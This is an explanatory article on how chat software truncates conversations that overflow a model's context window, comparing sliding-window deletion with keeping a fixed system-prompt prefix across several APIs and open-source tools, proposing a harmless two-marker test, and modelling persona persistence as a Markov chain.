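# How chat models handle a full context window: dropping the earliest tokens or keeping a fixed prefix

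## What a chat model sees and what happens when the window is full

A chat model is a language model, a program that predicts text, which people use by exchanging messages with it. It can read only a limited amount of text at a time. When a conversation exceeds this limit, software between the user and the model has to leave part of it out. The software can simply delete the earliest text, or it can keep a fixed opening, usually the developer's instructions, and delete text that comes after it. The choice matters most when those instructions give the model a character or standing rules, because deleting the earliest text eventually removes them.

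### Tokens, messages and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, but the division depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text for a particular model. The software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, which can split the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the top of that range, the same token limit holds about a quarter less text.

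Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. A request that fills the window leaves no room for an answer, so a conversation has to stay some way below the window's limit.

Inside the window, a chat is a series of messages, with one role label for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. The system prompt, which the developer writes and the user often never sees, usually comes first. Willison describes system prompts as the hidden prompts that applications use to specify how they should behave. Before the model reads any of this, software joins the messages and their role labels into one long string of tokens, which the model then extends.

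The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software must resend any earlier text the model needs. Chatting with a model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. For the tenth turn of a conversation, the software sends turns one to nine again, followed by the new message. Anthropic describes each input as containing all the previous history plus the current message, with the output becoming part of a later input. A product that seems to remember a user from last week puts stored text back into the request. Providers sometimes store intermediate results for an opening that recurs across requests, which reduces computation, but those results come from the same text and preserve nothing that has been dropped from it.

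Even a full history can leave out the reasoning that led to a model's earlier replies. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's interface automatically removes it from earlier turns. While the model is in the middle of using a tool, however, the reasoning behind the tool request has to stay.

### What a persona rests on

A persona is the character, tone and standing rules that a model shows in a conversation. The model starts afresh on every call, so its persona has to come from three sources each time. Training gives all conversations the same default, typically a polite general-purpose assistant. The system prompt can assign a different persona. The model's own earlier replies also maintain the persona while they remain in the window, because a language model continues text. If the assistant has talked like a pirate for twenty turns, its next reply is likely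 to sound like a pirate too.

Truncation removes part of a conversation so that the rest fits in the context window. It can remove the system prompt and old replies, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. If truncation removes the system prompt first, the replies the model wrote under that prompt maintain the persona for a while. Once those replies are also removed, the model imitates replies it wrote without instructions in its context.

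When a model drops a persona, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is its training or its context window. In the comments on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Cleo Nardo's March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader described trying to make GPT-4 play a Keeper, a type of character from a fictional world. The system message held a wiki page about Keepers, excerpts of fiction, and a story in which the model was a Keeper who had died in a plane crash and woken up in a chatroom. GPT-4 played the part at the level of middling fan fiction, then "pretty quickly" went mostly back to its usual assistant voice. The reader suspected the training and thought a model with less fine-tuning towards the helpful-assistant character might do better. Someone replied that the context window was probably too small for the job.

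Nobody in the thread checked which explanation was right. Protecting the system message would have helped if the window overflowed and the software deleted it, but not if the model's training overrode it while it was still there. The speed of the change suggests training was the cause, since a short exchange doesn't fill a window. However, a wiki page and a stack of fiction could have used up a good part of GPT-4's 8,192 tokens before the conversation began.

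### The two rules

Suppose a window holds four tokens, and we number tokens in the order they appear. Tokens 1 to 4 fill the window, so when the model generates token 5, one token has to be dropped.

Sliding-window deletion always removes the earliest token, so when token 5 arrives in a full window of 1, 2, 3, 4, the window becomes 2, 3, 4, 5. A fixed prefix is a set of tokens at the start of the window that truncation never removes. If tokens 1 and 2 are the fixed prefix, truncation removes token 3 instead, and the window becomes 1, 2, 4, 5. When token 6 arrives, truncation removes token 4, and the window becomes 1, 2, 5, 6.

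| After generating | Sliding-window deletion | First two tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| token 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| token 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| token 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| token 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| token 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |

By token 8, sliding-window deletion has replaced every token that was in the window at the start. Tokens 1 and 2 now affect the next token only through any influence they had on tokens 5 to 8. Under the fixed-prefix rule, tokens 1 and 2 stay in the window and affect each new token directly, however long the process runs.

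Keeping a fixed prefix leaves less room for recent text, though. In a window of *N* tokens, sliding-window deletion keeps the latest *N* tokens, while a fixed prefix of *p* tokens leaves room for only the latest *N* − *p*. In the toy window, this halves the recent text. A 1,500-token system prompt would take up about 18% of an 8,192-token window and 0.15% of a million-token one.

Keeping a fixed prefix also joins text that was not adjacent in the original. In the window 1, 2, 5, 6, token 5 directly follows token 2, and unless the software inserts a notice, the model has no sign that anything is missing.

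In practice, software seldom deletes single tokens. *De-duplicating context in the chat sliding window*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, describes a version of the sliding window in which the program adds context to the prompt until it reaches the model's maximum, then ignores any older messages that remain. A commenter under *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* reported that the simpler rules in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, usually drop an entire message at a time. As in the four-token window, the oldest text is lost first, so the system prompt is lost before anything else unless someone has exempted it.

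### The 2023 argument over whether deletion matters

Nardo's post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, described only one of the two rules, sliding-window deletion. According to the post, a running GPT model appends a token to the end of the prompt at each step and deletes one from the beginning. Nardo was criticizing the habit of picturing a model as adding tokens to an ever longer text. All GPT models delete in the same way but write differently, so people treat deletion as "tedious garbage collection" and ignore it. Nardo considered this a mistake, because a system that only wrote or only deleted would behave differently from the real one.

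The post therefore separates "Static GPT", the network that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token, from "Dynamic GPT", the process of running the network repeatedly while old tokens drop off. Nardo went on to analyse the process as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The separation is useful even without the mathematics, because swapping one truncation rule for the other changes the process but not the network, so studying the network alone won't reveal the difference.

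The second rule came from a commenter, who agreed that deletion deserved attention but said that the first token does not always have to be the one dropped. The commenter called keeping a prefix trivial and gave the example of a window that goes from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 4, 5 and then to 1, 2, 5, 6. One could treat the prefix as part of the network, and the remaining text would then slide as Nardo described. But each prefix would in effect make a different network with its own long-run behaviour, which is why the commenter thought the distinction important.

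The same reader guessed that ChatGPT already kept its hidden prompt. If users could have removed the prompt by overfilling the context window, people who traded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) would presumably have discovered this. The inference is reasonable, but it rests only on the absence of such reports.

One reader asked where token deletion was used in practice, because they thought GPT-4's window was so long that users rarely exceeded it and that basically all the interesting behaviour would occur within 32,000 tokens. Nardo acknowledged that others had raised the same doubt and was tempted to defer to them, but argued that 32,000 tokens seemed close to infinite only because people weren't yet using the space. They could fill it with a summary of facts about the user, news from after the end of training, or a long library of prompt text for later use. Microsoft's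 Bing chatbot was already putting search results there. Nardo expected that someone would find a way to use a window of any size.

Another commenter replied from experience that anyone who has had long conversations with models whose windows hold 1,000 to 8,000 tokens becomes "painfully aware" of token deletion. The commenter acknowledged that the newer leading models had windows as long as a novel, but added that even with a longer window, recall tends to get worse as the text grows, especially for material in the middle.

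The most concrete objection came from a commenter who built software on these models and said Nardo's first remark didn't match the GPT they knew. They reported that OpenAI's API deleted no tokens. If a request exceeded the window, the API returned an error, and the developer had to decide what to cut. Most prompts were much smaller than the window anyway, since they had to leave room for the reply.

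The objection is right about OpenAI's interface, and it usefully corrects the post. Deleting the first token is one of several policies that a person can choose or a library can apply by default, rather than a built-in property of GPT models. Deletion still matters, but the decision falls to the developer, who may not know there is one to make. The doubter was probably right about how rarely deletion happened in the typical chat of 2023, which ended long before it filled 32,000 tokens. Nardo's forecast that people would find ways to fill larger windows has proved more accurate since.

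### Window sizes in 2026, and why long sessions still fill them

GPT-4 launched with a window of 8,192 tokens. OpenAI also offered limited access to a version with 32,768 tokens, which it estimated at about 50 pages of text. By June 2026, Anthropic's guide listed a window of one million tokens, or roughly 1,500 pages by OpenAI's estimate, for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, had 200,000 tokens, as did Opus 4.8 on Microsoft's Foundry service. Willison noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Google also had million-token models.

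Ordinary conversation takes a long time to fill a million-token window. *Compressing Coding Agent Context at Models' Native Representation Layer*, a 2026 newsletter post, used a transcript of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) building a small task-management program over 57 turns. Twelve of those turns fit into 4,096 tokens, or about 340 tokens a turn. At that rate, a million tokens would last about 2,900 turns.

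Heavier use fills the window much sooner. A coding agent reads whole files and the output of its tools, and all of it stays in the history. Anthropic allows up to 600 images or PDF pages in a single request. It also allows up to 128,000 tokens in a single reply from Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so a developer who reserves space for the longest possible reply has 872,000 tokens left for everything else. An agent can also fill the window without a person typing. Willison reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had gained a command that keeps it looping until it determines that its goal is complete or uses up a token budget.

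Many developers also have reasons to trim the context well before the window is full, most obviously price. In March 2026, Willison found that Anthropic charged its standard rate across the full million tokens for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens with GPT-5.4 and Google above 200,000 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers who want to avoid the surcharge have to keep their prompts within those limits, even if the model accepts longer ones.

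Resending the history adds up even below those thresholds. If every turn adds the same amount of text, each request grows linearly, but the total sent over the conversation grows with the square of the number of turns. The 57-turn coding session would end with a request of about 19,000 tokens and would send the model more than half a million tokens in total.

The other reason is quality. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot", and that choosing what goes into the window matters as much as how much space there is. The commenter with the small windows had observed something similar. A developer may therefore want to drop old turns even when the window has plenty of room left, and any program that drops turns needs a rule for which ones.

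## Finding out which truncation rule a system uses

A chat product behaves the same under either truncation rule until its window is full, and after that the user may notice only a gradual change in tone. For the best-known interfaces and tools, most of the answer is in the documentation or source code. For other systems, a tester can plant two harmless instructions in a conversation and see which one the model still follows after the conversation outgrows the window.

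### What can happen at the limit

Software that receives more text than fits can do one of five things.

| At the limit, the software | Persona instructions | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| refuses the request | intact, but there is no reply | an error |
| stops partway through the reply | intact, but the next request will be too long | a reply that breaks off |
| drops the oldest messages | lost, usually before anything else | often nothing at first |
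| drops the oldest messages but keeps the system prompt | intact | the model forgets early turns |
| summarises older turns | depends on what goes into the summary | sometimes a notice |

Refusing and stopping are easy to notice, and neither affects the persona. But a developer who wants to hide error messages from users can add code that deletes or summarizes text, so a product can silently delete text even when the API it uses never does. Someone trying to find the rule has to check the provider's API, any library that calls it, and the product's own code.

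### OpenAI's Responses API

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses API, lists a "truncation" parameter with two settings. Under the default, "disabled", a request that is too long fails with an error, much as the developer in the 2023 thread had reported. Under "auto", the service drops items (messages, tool calls or tool outputs) from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits.

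A developer can put the persona in a separate "instructions" field or in a system message at the start of the input. The description of "auto" makes no exception for either, so on a literal reading the system message would be dropped first. The instructions field is probably safer, because it is not an item in the conversation and the developer supplies it with each request. This is an inference from OpenAI's description of the field, so anyone who depends on it should test both placements.

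A persona set in the instructions field can also disappear without any truncation. When a program continues a conversation by passing the ID of the previous response, OpenAI does not carry over the earlier instructions. If the developer sets the persona only on the first request, it is missing from the second turn, even though the context window is almost empty.

Older descriptions of "auto" contradict the current one. In October 2025, the developer ammario (2025) merged a pull request (a proposed code change) that switched "auto" on and described it as dropping input items "in the middle of the conversation". The phrase came from OpenAI and appears in its Java library documentation, *Class Response.Truncation*. In the forum thread *Documentation issues*, a user quoted the phrase from the API reference and complained that it made no sense.

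"Middle" and "beginning" could describe the same cut. If the service places the system message first and removes the oldest turns after it, those turns are at the beginning of the conversation and in the middle of the full input. A user in the thread *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?* read the older wording, "middle", this way, citing the word "post-instruction" in the description of a setting for the Realtime API, OpenAI's interface for live conversation. This reading is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it is a single word about a different interface. If the two words are meant literally, the change from "middle" to "beginning" reverses the prediction for the persona, since dropping the middle keeps the opening.

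The pull request also shows that a setting in a program's code may not reach the API. The library the program used to call OpenAI did not pass on the truncation setting, so the first version of the change had no effect. ammario then made the program insert the setting directly into each request. After that, an existing test that expected an overflow error failed, because "auto" prevented the error.

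*Create a model response* describes "auto" as truncating only when the input exceeds the model's window. But in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that it cut anything above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000. The model was GPT-5.2, which accepts 272,000 tokens of input, according to another participant.

A participant investigated using OpenAI's token-counting endpoint, which reports an input's length without generating a reply. A single message of 700,000 characters came to 136,406 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with it set to "auto". When the participant split the text into two messages of 350,000 characters each, nothing was cut. With one message of 400,000 characters and one of 300,000, the count fell by 5,949 tokens, exactly enough to bring the larger message down from 77,951 to 72,002. The limit therefore applied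 to each message rather than to the whole conversation.

An ordinary chat made of short messages would never reach that limit. A persona prompt that included a book's worth of reference text might, but nobody in the thread tested which end of a long message gets cut. The method is useful in many other cases too. If the count is lower under "auto" than under "disabled", you can tell that text was cut, but not where.

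A saved transcript can't show which truncation rule a system uses, because it can still contain a system message that the model no longer receives. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, items in a stored conversation are exempt from the 30-day expiry that applies to other responses. A user in the thread *Conversations API* added that no automatic process deletes the messages.

### Anthropic's and Google's interfaces

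When the context window fills up, Anthropic's API cuts the reply short and leaves the history unchanged. With Claude 4.5 models and newer ones, it accepts a request even if the input plus the longest permitted reply would exceed the window. If the reply then fills the window, generation stops and the API returns the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded". With earlier models, the API rejects such a request with an error unless the developer opts in to the newer behaviour. A program that ignores the stop reason may store an incomplete reply as if it were complete.

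Chat products built on the same models can behave differently. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can also use a rolling "first in, first out" system, which is sliding-window deletion. The footnote describes an option, so it isn't evidence that claude.ai works this way today. It also doesn't specify whether the system prompt counts as "first in" and would be dropped first.

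Google is more explicit about its Live API, which handles spoken and video conversations. According to Google's *SlidingWindow interface*, the window discards content from the beginning, but system instructions always remain at the start. Google's sliding window therefore keeps a fixed prefix, despite its name. The remaining conversation always begins with a user's turn, so the cut never separates a reply from the message it answered.

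The developer has to switch this mechanism on. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* gives the limits without it as about 15 minutes for audio sessions and two minutes for sessions with video. If the history exceeds the window, the model may hallucinate or slow down, or the server may end the session.

When the mechanism is on, the server by default acts once the context reaches 102,400 tokens, which is 80% of the 128,000-token window, and removes about half of them (51,200) at once. Google says the server discards the oldest turns "or" summarises them, but doesn't specify when it does each.

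Developers can also change the persona during a session. Google's *Start and manage live sessions* explains that a program can send new system instructions, which stay in effect until the session ends. A tester therefore needs to know which instructions are in force before concluding that a rule has disappeared.

Some products notify users when they truncate a conversation. Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, have posted a notice they received that *the server cleared a prefix of the conversation* as it grew too large. The notice shows that the earliest text was removed, but not whether the tool's own system prompt was removed too.

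### Open-source tools

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, exempts system messages from deletion. In version 0.5.13, the code starts with the latest message and adds older ones one at a time. At each step it places any earlier system messages in front, counts the tokens, and stops once the total exceeds the window. System messages from the middle of a conversation also survive, but they move to the front when Ollama deletes the messages around them.

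However, if the system message and first user message together exceed the window, the loop stops before it collects the system message, and the code builds the prompt from the user message alone. In that version, pasting a long document into a new chat could remove the persona immediately. Ollama records truncation only in its debug log, and FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson from a course on Ollama, says that users with default settings see no error or warning.

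vLLM, software for running models on a server, refuses prompts that are too long unless the developer sets a length to cut them to. If the developer does, vLLM slices the finished string of tokens, in which the system prompt has no special status. A cut from the left removes the system prompt first and can begin in the middle of a sentence. A cut from the right keeps the system prompt but removes the user's newest message. If the developer doesn't choose a side, the tokenizer's default decides, so two models on the same software could lose opposite ends. The setting that trims a prompt to the maximum length leaves room for a reply of only one token.

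For open-source tools, the code of the installed version is better evidence than a forum answer. For example, the answer in the forum thread *Does vLLM support token truncation?* mentions only cutting tokens from the left, but vLLM's current code can cut from either side.

LangChain doesn't protect the system prompt by default. Its *trim_messages* function keeps the latest messages that fit and treats the system message like any other. To protect the system message, the developer has to put it first and set "include_system" to true, which LangChain recommends in the function's documentation. In the example there, the system message tells the assistant to answer every question with a joke, and the limit is 45 tokens. The recommended settings keep that instruction and the latest question, while the defaults would drop the instruction.

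LangChain's TextGen wrapper, an older part of the library, cuts even sooner. It removes the earliest tokens of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens, unless the developer changes that limit, and its description mentions no exception for a system prompt. With a 1,500-token system prompt, the persona would begin to disappear after about 550 tokens of conversation.

The open-source library kani has the opposite default. According to its *Build the Chat Prompt*, it always includes the system prompt and any messages the developer marks as permanent, then fills the remaining space with the latest messages. A developer choosing between the two libraries may decide what happens to the persona without knowing it.

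### The two-marker test

When the documentation and code don't show which truncation rule a system uses, a tester can put one test instruction in the system prompt and another in the first user message. Each instruction should be harmless, easy to check, and something the model would not do by itself. For example, the system prompt could tell the model to end its reply with "heron" whenever a message mentions a lantern, and the first user message could ask it to begin its reply with "cobalt" in the same situation. One question about lanterns then tests both instructions.

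The rules need a trigger because, if every reply ended in "heron", the model could keep copying that ending from its earlier replies after the rule had been dropped. If the filler text never mentions a lantern, no reply shows the pattern before the final question. The first user message should also ask for only "OK" in response, so that the model doesn't restate the rule.

The procedure is as follows:

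1. Ask the lantern question in a short conversation. If either marker fails, choose different rules, because the model has to follow both when nothing is missing.
2. In a new conversation, add neutral text until it fills about 90% of the window, then ask the question.
3. Repeat at about 110%, 150% and 250% of the window, with a new conversation each time. The model's answer to the lantern question contains the markers, so reusing a conversation would spoil the next result.
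4. Run each length at least five times, and in half the runs swap the two marker words, in case the model finds one easier to remember.

The tester has to count the model's replies and any hidden instructions as well as the filler. Spreading the filler over many messages is best, since a single huge one may hit a separate limit, as happened with GPT-5.2. Elapsed time is a poor substitute for a token count. At Google's stated rate of 25 tokens per second, audio input alone would take about 85 minutes to fill the Live API's window, yet Google limits audio sessions to 15 minutes.

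If the limit is adjustable, lowering it lets the tester run the test with far fewer tokens. The Live API can begin cutting at as few as 5,000 tokens, and users can also set Ollama's context length. In a consumer product that hides its system prompt, the tester can use the field for custom instructions or a character description instead. The result then applies to that field, which is the part the user controls.

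### Reading the four outcomes

**If both markers work** past the limit, both rules still reach the model in some form. The window may be larger than the tester thought, which a longer conversation would reveal. The product may also protect the first user message from truncation, as kani allows, or a summary may have preserved both rules.

If only the system marker works, the system probably keeps a fixed prefix, provided that the user marker still worked at 90%. A product that reinserts the persona with every message would give the same result.

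**If only the user marker works**, sliding-window deletion may have removed the system prompt but not yet the first user message. Adding more filler should then make the user marker fail too. If it keeps working however much filler the tester adds, deletion from the front can't be the cause. More likely, the software replaced the system prompt or never sent it. MasihS reported such a case in *Multiple system prompt messages not supported by Gemini OpenAI compatibility*: when a conversation contained several system messages, only the latest took effect.

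**If neither marker works**, sliding-window deletion is the leading explanation, but a summary that left out both rules or a cut from the right that removed the lantern question would produce the same result. To check for a cut from the right, the tester can make the final message ask something with a definite answer, such as what fuel a hurricane lantern burns. A reply that ignores the question suggests that the newest text is missing.

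### Why one failed marker does not prove deletion

A model is very unlikely to produce "heron" by chance, so a reply that ends with it shows that the rule was still in the window, either in its original form or in a summary. If "heron" is missing, the model may still have had the rule in its window but not followed it. Context rot, which Anthropic warns developers about, can cause this. Training may also outweigh an instruction, as one reader suspected when GPT-4 stopped playing a Keeper.

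Models also sometimes miss instructions, so the test needs repeated runs. If a model follows a marker rule nine times out of ten, one failure is unremarkable, but five independent failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 100,000 attempts.

The runs at 90% help to separate deletion from poor recall. If a marker works in all of them and fails in every run at 110%, deletion is much more likely to be the cause, because recall would not normally collapse over such a small difference in length. Failures that begin earlier and gradually become more common suggest that the model is failing to use text that is still in its context.

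If the limit is adjustable, the tester can get stronger evidence by changing only the limit. Suppose the model recalls "heron" from a 20,000-token conversation when the limit is 32,000 tokens, but consistently fails to when the limit is 8,000. The conversation's length can't explain the difference, because it hasn't changed.

Token counts provide a check that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Many APIs report each request's input token count, which normally rises every turn in an uncut conversation. If it levels off or falls, the software has probably removed or condensed something, although on Anthropic's API the automatic removal of old reasoning after tool use can also lower the count. If a system marker stops working on the same turn that the count drops, that is good evidence that the removed text included the persona instructions.

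## What dropping the earliest tokens does to long-run behaviour

A simple mathematical model shows what can happen to a persona after sliding-window deletion has removed the system prompt. In the very long run, the opening of the conversation has no effect on the persona, but reaching that point may take longer than any real conversation lasts.

### The window as a Markov chain

Suppose the window holds exactly *k* tokens. The window state is the sequence of those tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds the new token to the end and deletes the earliest one, which produces the next window state.

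The probabilities for the next token depend only on the *k* tokens in the window, however the conversation began, so the process is a Markov chain. The chain is finite because a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows only *V*ᵏ different windows. For GPT-3, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives this number as about 10⁹⁶²⁸.

Each window can lead directly to only *V* others, because all but one of its tokens carry over to the next window. After *k* steps, though, the model has replaced every token in the window, so any string of *k* tokens could in principle follow any other.

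*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the same construction to much simpler n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The construction also covers conversations that haven't filled their window yet, which just add some shorter states that the chain passes through once. Software that deletes whole messages still produces a finite Markov chain, as long as the window's contents alone determine what it deletes.

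### Why the opening stops mattering

A stationary distribution is the long-run share of time that a random process spends in each state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model running under sliding-window deletion has exactly one stationary distribution, and that the model approaches it whatever the prompt.

The proof assumes that the model's last step is a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* gives two conditions, and this assumption guarantees both. The first is that every window can eventually lead to every other, which holds because any string of *k* tokens, the length of a window, has some chance of coming next. The second is that the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. This holds because a window of one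 token repeated *k* times can be followed immediately by an identical window.

One chat might start with instructions to talk like a pirate and another with instructions to talk like a lawyer. If both models keep writing for long enough with nobody intervening, any given window becomes as likely in one chat as in the other. Neither has to settle on a single persona, because the stationary distribution could include some pirate talk, some legal advice and a lot of other text.

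Zekri and colleagues suggest that the stationary distribution reflects how often different text appeared in training. They trained a tiny model on 40 binary digits, each of which depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. Its stationary distribution was almost uniform over the windows that had appeared in training. That fits their interpretation, but the model had only eight possible full windows. A chat model is trained further on dialogue, so its long-run output needn't resemble the web pages and books it was first trained on.

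### How fast the chain has to forget

To work out a minimum speed of forgetting, suppose each of the *V* tokens has probability at least *d* in every context. We can then divide each draw into two stages without changing any token's overall probability. With probability *Vd*, the software ignores the context and picks a token uniformly from the vocabulary. Otherwise, it picks from what is left of the model's distribution.

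If *k* draws in a row don't depend on the context, the window contains only random tokens and the opening no longer has any influence. The chance of this in a given block of *k* tokens is (*Vd*)ᵏ.

Two chats with different openings can be run with the same random draws. After a block of *k* draws that all ignore the context, the two windows are identical and stay identical, so the chance that they still differ is multiplied by at most 1 − (*Vd*)ᵏ every *k* tokens. That chance is an upper bound on the gap between the two chats, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event in their windows.

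The bound is informative for a very small model. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a minimum probability of 0.1 and a window of three tokens, (*Vd*)ᵏ is 0.2³, or 0.008. The bound on the gap then falls by 0.8% every three tokens and halves after about 260 tokens.

The bound is useless at a realistic window length. Even if 99% of the draws ignored the context, so that the model wrote almost pure gibberish, the chance that all the draws in a block ignored it would be only about one in a billion for a window of 2,048 tokens. Real models give most tokens a tiny probability. If *d* were 10⁻¹⁰ and the vocabulary were the size of GPT-3's, the guaranteed reduction per window would be about one part in 10¹⁰⁸⁵².

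The convergence bound that Zekri and colleagues prove has the same weakness. They define ε as the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in *k* steps, and show that their bound on the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε for each window of tokens. To compare their toy model with real language models, they set ε to 10⁻⁶. But the probabilities of all possible next windows must add up to 1, so with 10⁹⁶²⁸ windows, the smallest can't be larger than 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸.

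They also conclude from the bound that models with larger windows need more steps to converge. This may be true, but a bound that shrinks more slowly doesn't prove that the actual gap does. The argument above relies on a whole window of random tokens appearing, and a conversation can stop depending on its opening after something much more ordinary, such as a change of subject.

The paper's toy experiment, which used a three-token window, measured convergence more directly by varying the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. At a temperature of 2, the chain reached its stationary distribution in 30 steps. At 1, a more common setting, it took 300. At 0.2, it still hadn't converged after a million steps. Even with such a short window, the starting tokens can evidently affect the output for a very long time if the model nearly always picks the most probable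 continuation.

A reader of *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* pointed out that the special token between documents in training text could make forgetting much faster, because models learn to disregard whatever comes before it. A document about cats and one about dogs, each followed by this token and the words "My name is", should therefore have the same continuation. If the token had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at every step, the different openings of two chats would typically stop affecting them within a few thousand tokens plus the length of the window. In a chat product, however, the software normally treats this token as the end of the reply, so the model doesn't carry on into a new document.

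### Why a persona can outlast its prompt

It is mathematically possible for a model to keep a persona long after the prompt that set it has been dropped from the context window. A plausible mechanism is that the model imitates its own earlier replies.

Jan K described a very simple case of such imitation in a 2023 post on "semiotic physics". The experiment used ada, an old and small OpenAI model, to generate sequences of coin flips, with the probability of every token except 0 and 1 set to zero. Once the model had produced the same digit four or five times in a row, it kept predicting that digit with high probability. This shows that a model's own output can replace whatever started the sequence as the main influence on what comes next. The experiment can't be used to estimate how long a persona lasts, because repeating a digit is much easier than staying in character.

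The loss could be slow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each time the model replaces a full window of text, pirate talk has a 1% chance of giving way to ordinary assistant talk, and assistant talk has a 0.1% chance of turning back into pirate talk. In the long run, the chat would be in pirate talk about 9% of the time. If it starts in pirate talk, the chance that it is in pirate talk would take about 63 windows to fall halfway from 100% to 9%. With a window of 8,192 tokens, that is more than half a million tokens.

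A persona that is still recognisable several context windows after the start of a conversation is weak evidence that the system prompt is still in context, because the model may just be copying its own earlier replies.

After the system prompt is dropped, a model can still imitate its earlier replies, but this preserves some parts of a persona better than others. Tone appears in almost every reply, so the window always contains plenty of examples of it. A rule about a rare situation may never have affected a reply. If the system prompt tells a pirate character never to recommend a dose of medicine, and nobody asks about medicine until the prompt has gone, the model has nothing in the window from which to reconstruct the rule and would have to fall back on its training. The pirate accent could stay the same, so a developer who judged the persona by its accent wouldn't notice that the rule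 was gone.

Users complicate this analysis because they remember text the software has deleted. Someone who has been calling the model "Captain" for an hour will probably continue, and each use puts part of the persona back into the window. Another user may tire of the pirate persona and ask for help with a spreadsheet. In both cases, the new text comes from outside the chain and can depend on events no longer in the window.

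So the window state of an ordinary chat isn't a Markov chain by itself. We would have to add the user's memory to the state, and then the proof of a single stationary distribution would no longer apply. The chain better describes a model that writes for a long time without interruption. Even an agent working alone usually receives files and search results from outside, which can keep its opening relevant or push its work in a new direction.

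### Loops and absorbing states

An absorbing state is one that a process never leaves once it enters. The simplest example in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* is a window of 2,048 zeros. The most likely next token is another zero, and when the software adds it and deletes a zero from the front, the window is unchanged.

The model receives only the latest 2,048 zeros, so its input is the same at the 5,000th step as at the 3,000th. The growing length therefore can't prompt it to break off with a joke about the reader's patience, as someone watching the output reach 5,000 zeros might expect. If the software never deleted anything, the input would get longer at every step, and the model could react to its length.

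A commenter noted that GPT's tokenizer can pack sixteen zeros into one token, so the string in the post would take up only a fraction of the window, but the example still works with enough zeros.

A model can also get stuck without repeating the same window. If it keeps writing "the dog and the dog and the dog", dropping the earliest tokens makes the window cycle through three states, which begin with "the", "dog" and "and". More generally, an absorbing set is a group of windows that the chain doesn't leave, even if it moves freely among them. Nardo's example is a window of random zeros and ones. The model gives each digit a probability of about one half, so the next window looks just as random.

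Another commenter disagreed with the last example and argued that randomness isn't stable, because sooner or later a pattern appears by chance, the model continues it, and the text becomes less and less random. Someone replied that this was statistically unlikely, because order disappears more easily than it emerges.

The commenter also made the stronger claim that truly random digits would eventually produce a window full of zeros. This is correct but doesn't matter in practice, since it would take around 10⁶¹⁷ tokens on average. Short patterns are a more serious problem. Fair coin flips produce five identical results in a row after 31 flips on average, and in Jan K's experiment a run of that length was enough for the ada model to continue the pattern. That supports the commenter, though not conclusively, because a window of 2,048 random digits gives a model much more evidence that the next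 digit will be random than it has at the start of a sequence.

Tomek Korbak raised a different objection in a comment on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. With ordinary sampling, the softmax always leaves some chance of escape, so no state is strictly absorbing. Nardo had allowed for this by defining an absorbing state as one that the model is unlikely ever to leave. Nardo replied that a temperature of zero would produce strictly absorbing states, because the model would then always choose the most likely token.

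The looser definition works only for a limited time, because small chances of leaving a loop add up. If the model has a 99.99% probability of staying in a loop at each token, it has only about a 37% chance of still being there after 10,000 tokens. This contradicts the claim in Nardo's post that a window with a probability close to 1 of staying the same for one step also has a probability close to 1 of staying the same for any number of steps.

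A developer's sampling settings can turn almost absorbing states into truly absorbing ones. Many products exclude the least likely tokens from sampling, which sets their probability to zero. A single stationary distribution is then no longer guaranteed. The model could have several loops it cannot leave, and the opening of the conversation could determine which one it ends up in.

With a softmax and a limited window, however, the model is certain to escape eventually. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen pointed out in a comment on an earlier version of Jan K's post that with an unlimited context, the model's confidence could rise fast enough as a run of zeros got longer to give the run a real chance of never ending.

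For example, suppose that after *n* zeros, the chance that the next token is not a zero is 1/*n*². Starting from two zeros, the chance that the run continues forever is one half. If deletion limits the window to 2,048 zeros, the chance of a nonzero token stops falling at 1 in 2,048², or about 1 in 4.2 million, because each further zero leaves the window unchanged. The run is then certain to end, after about 4.2 million more tokens on average once the window is full.

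### A model with two characters

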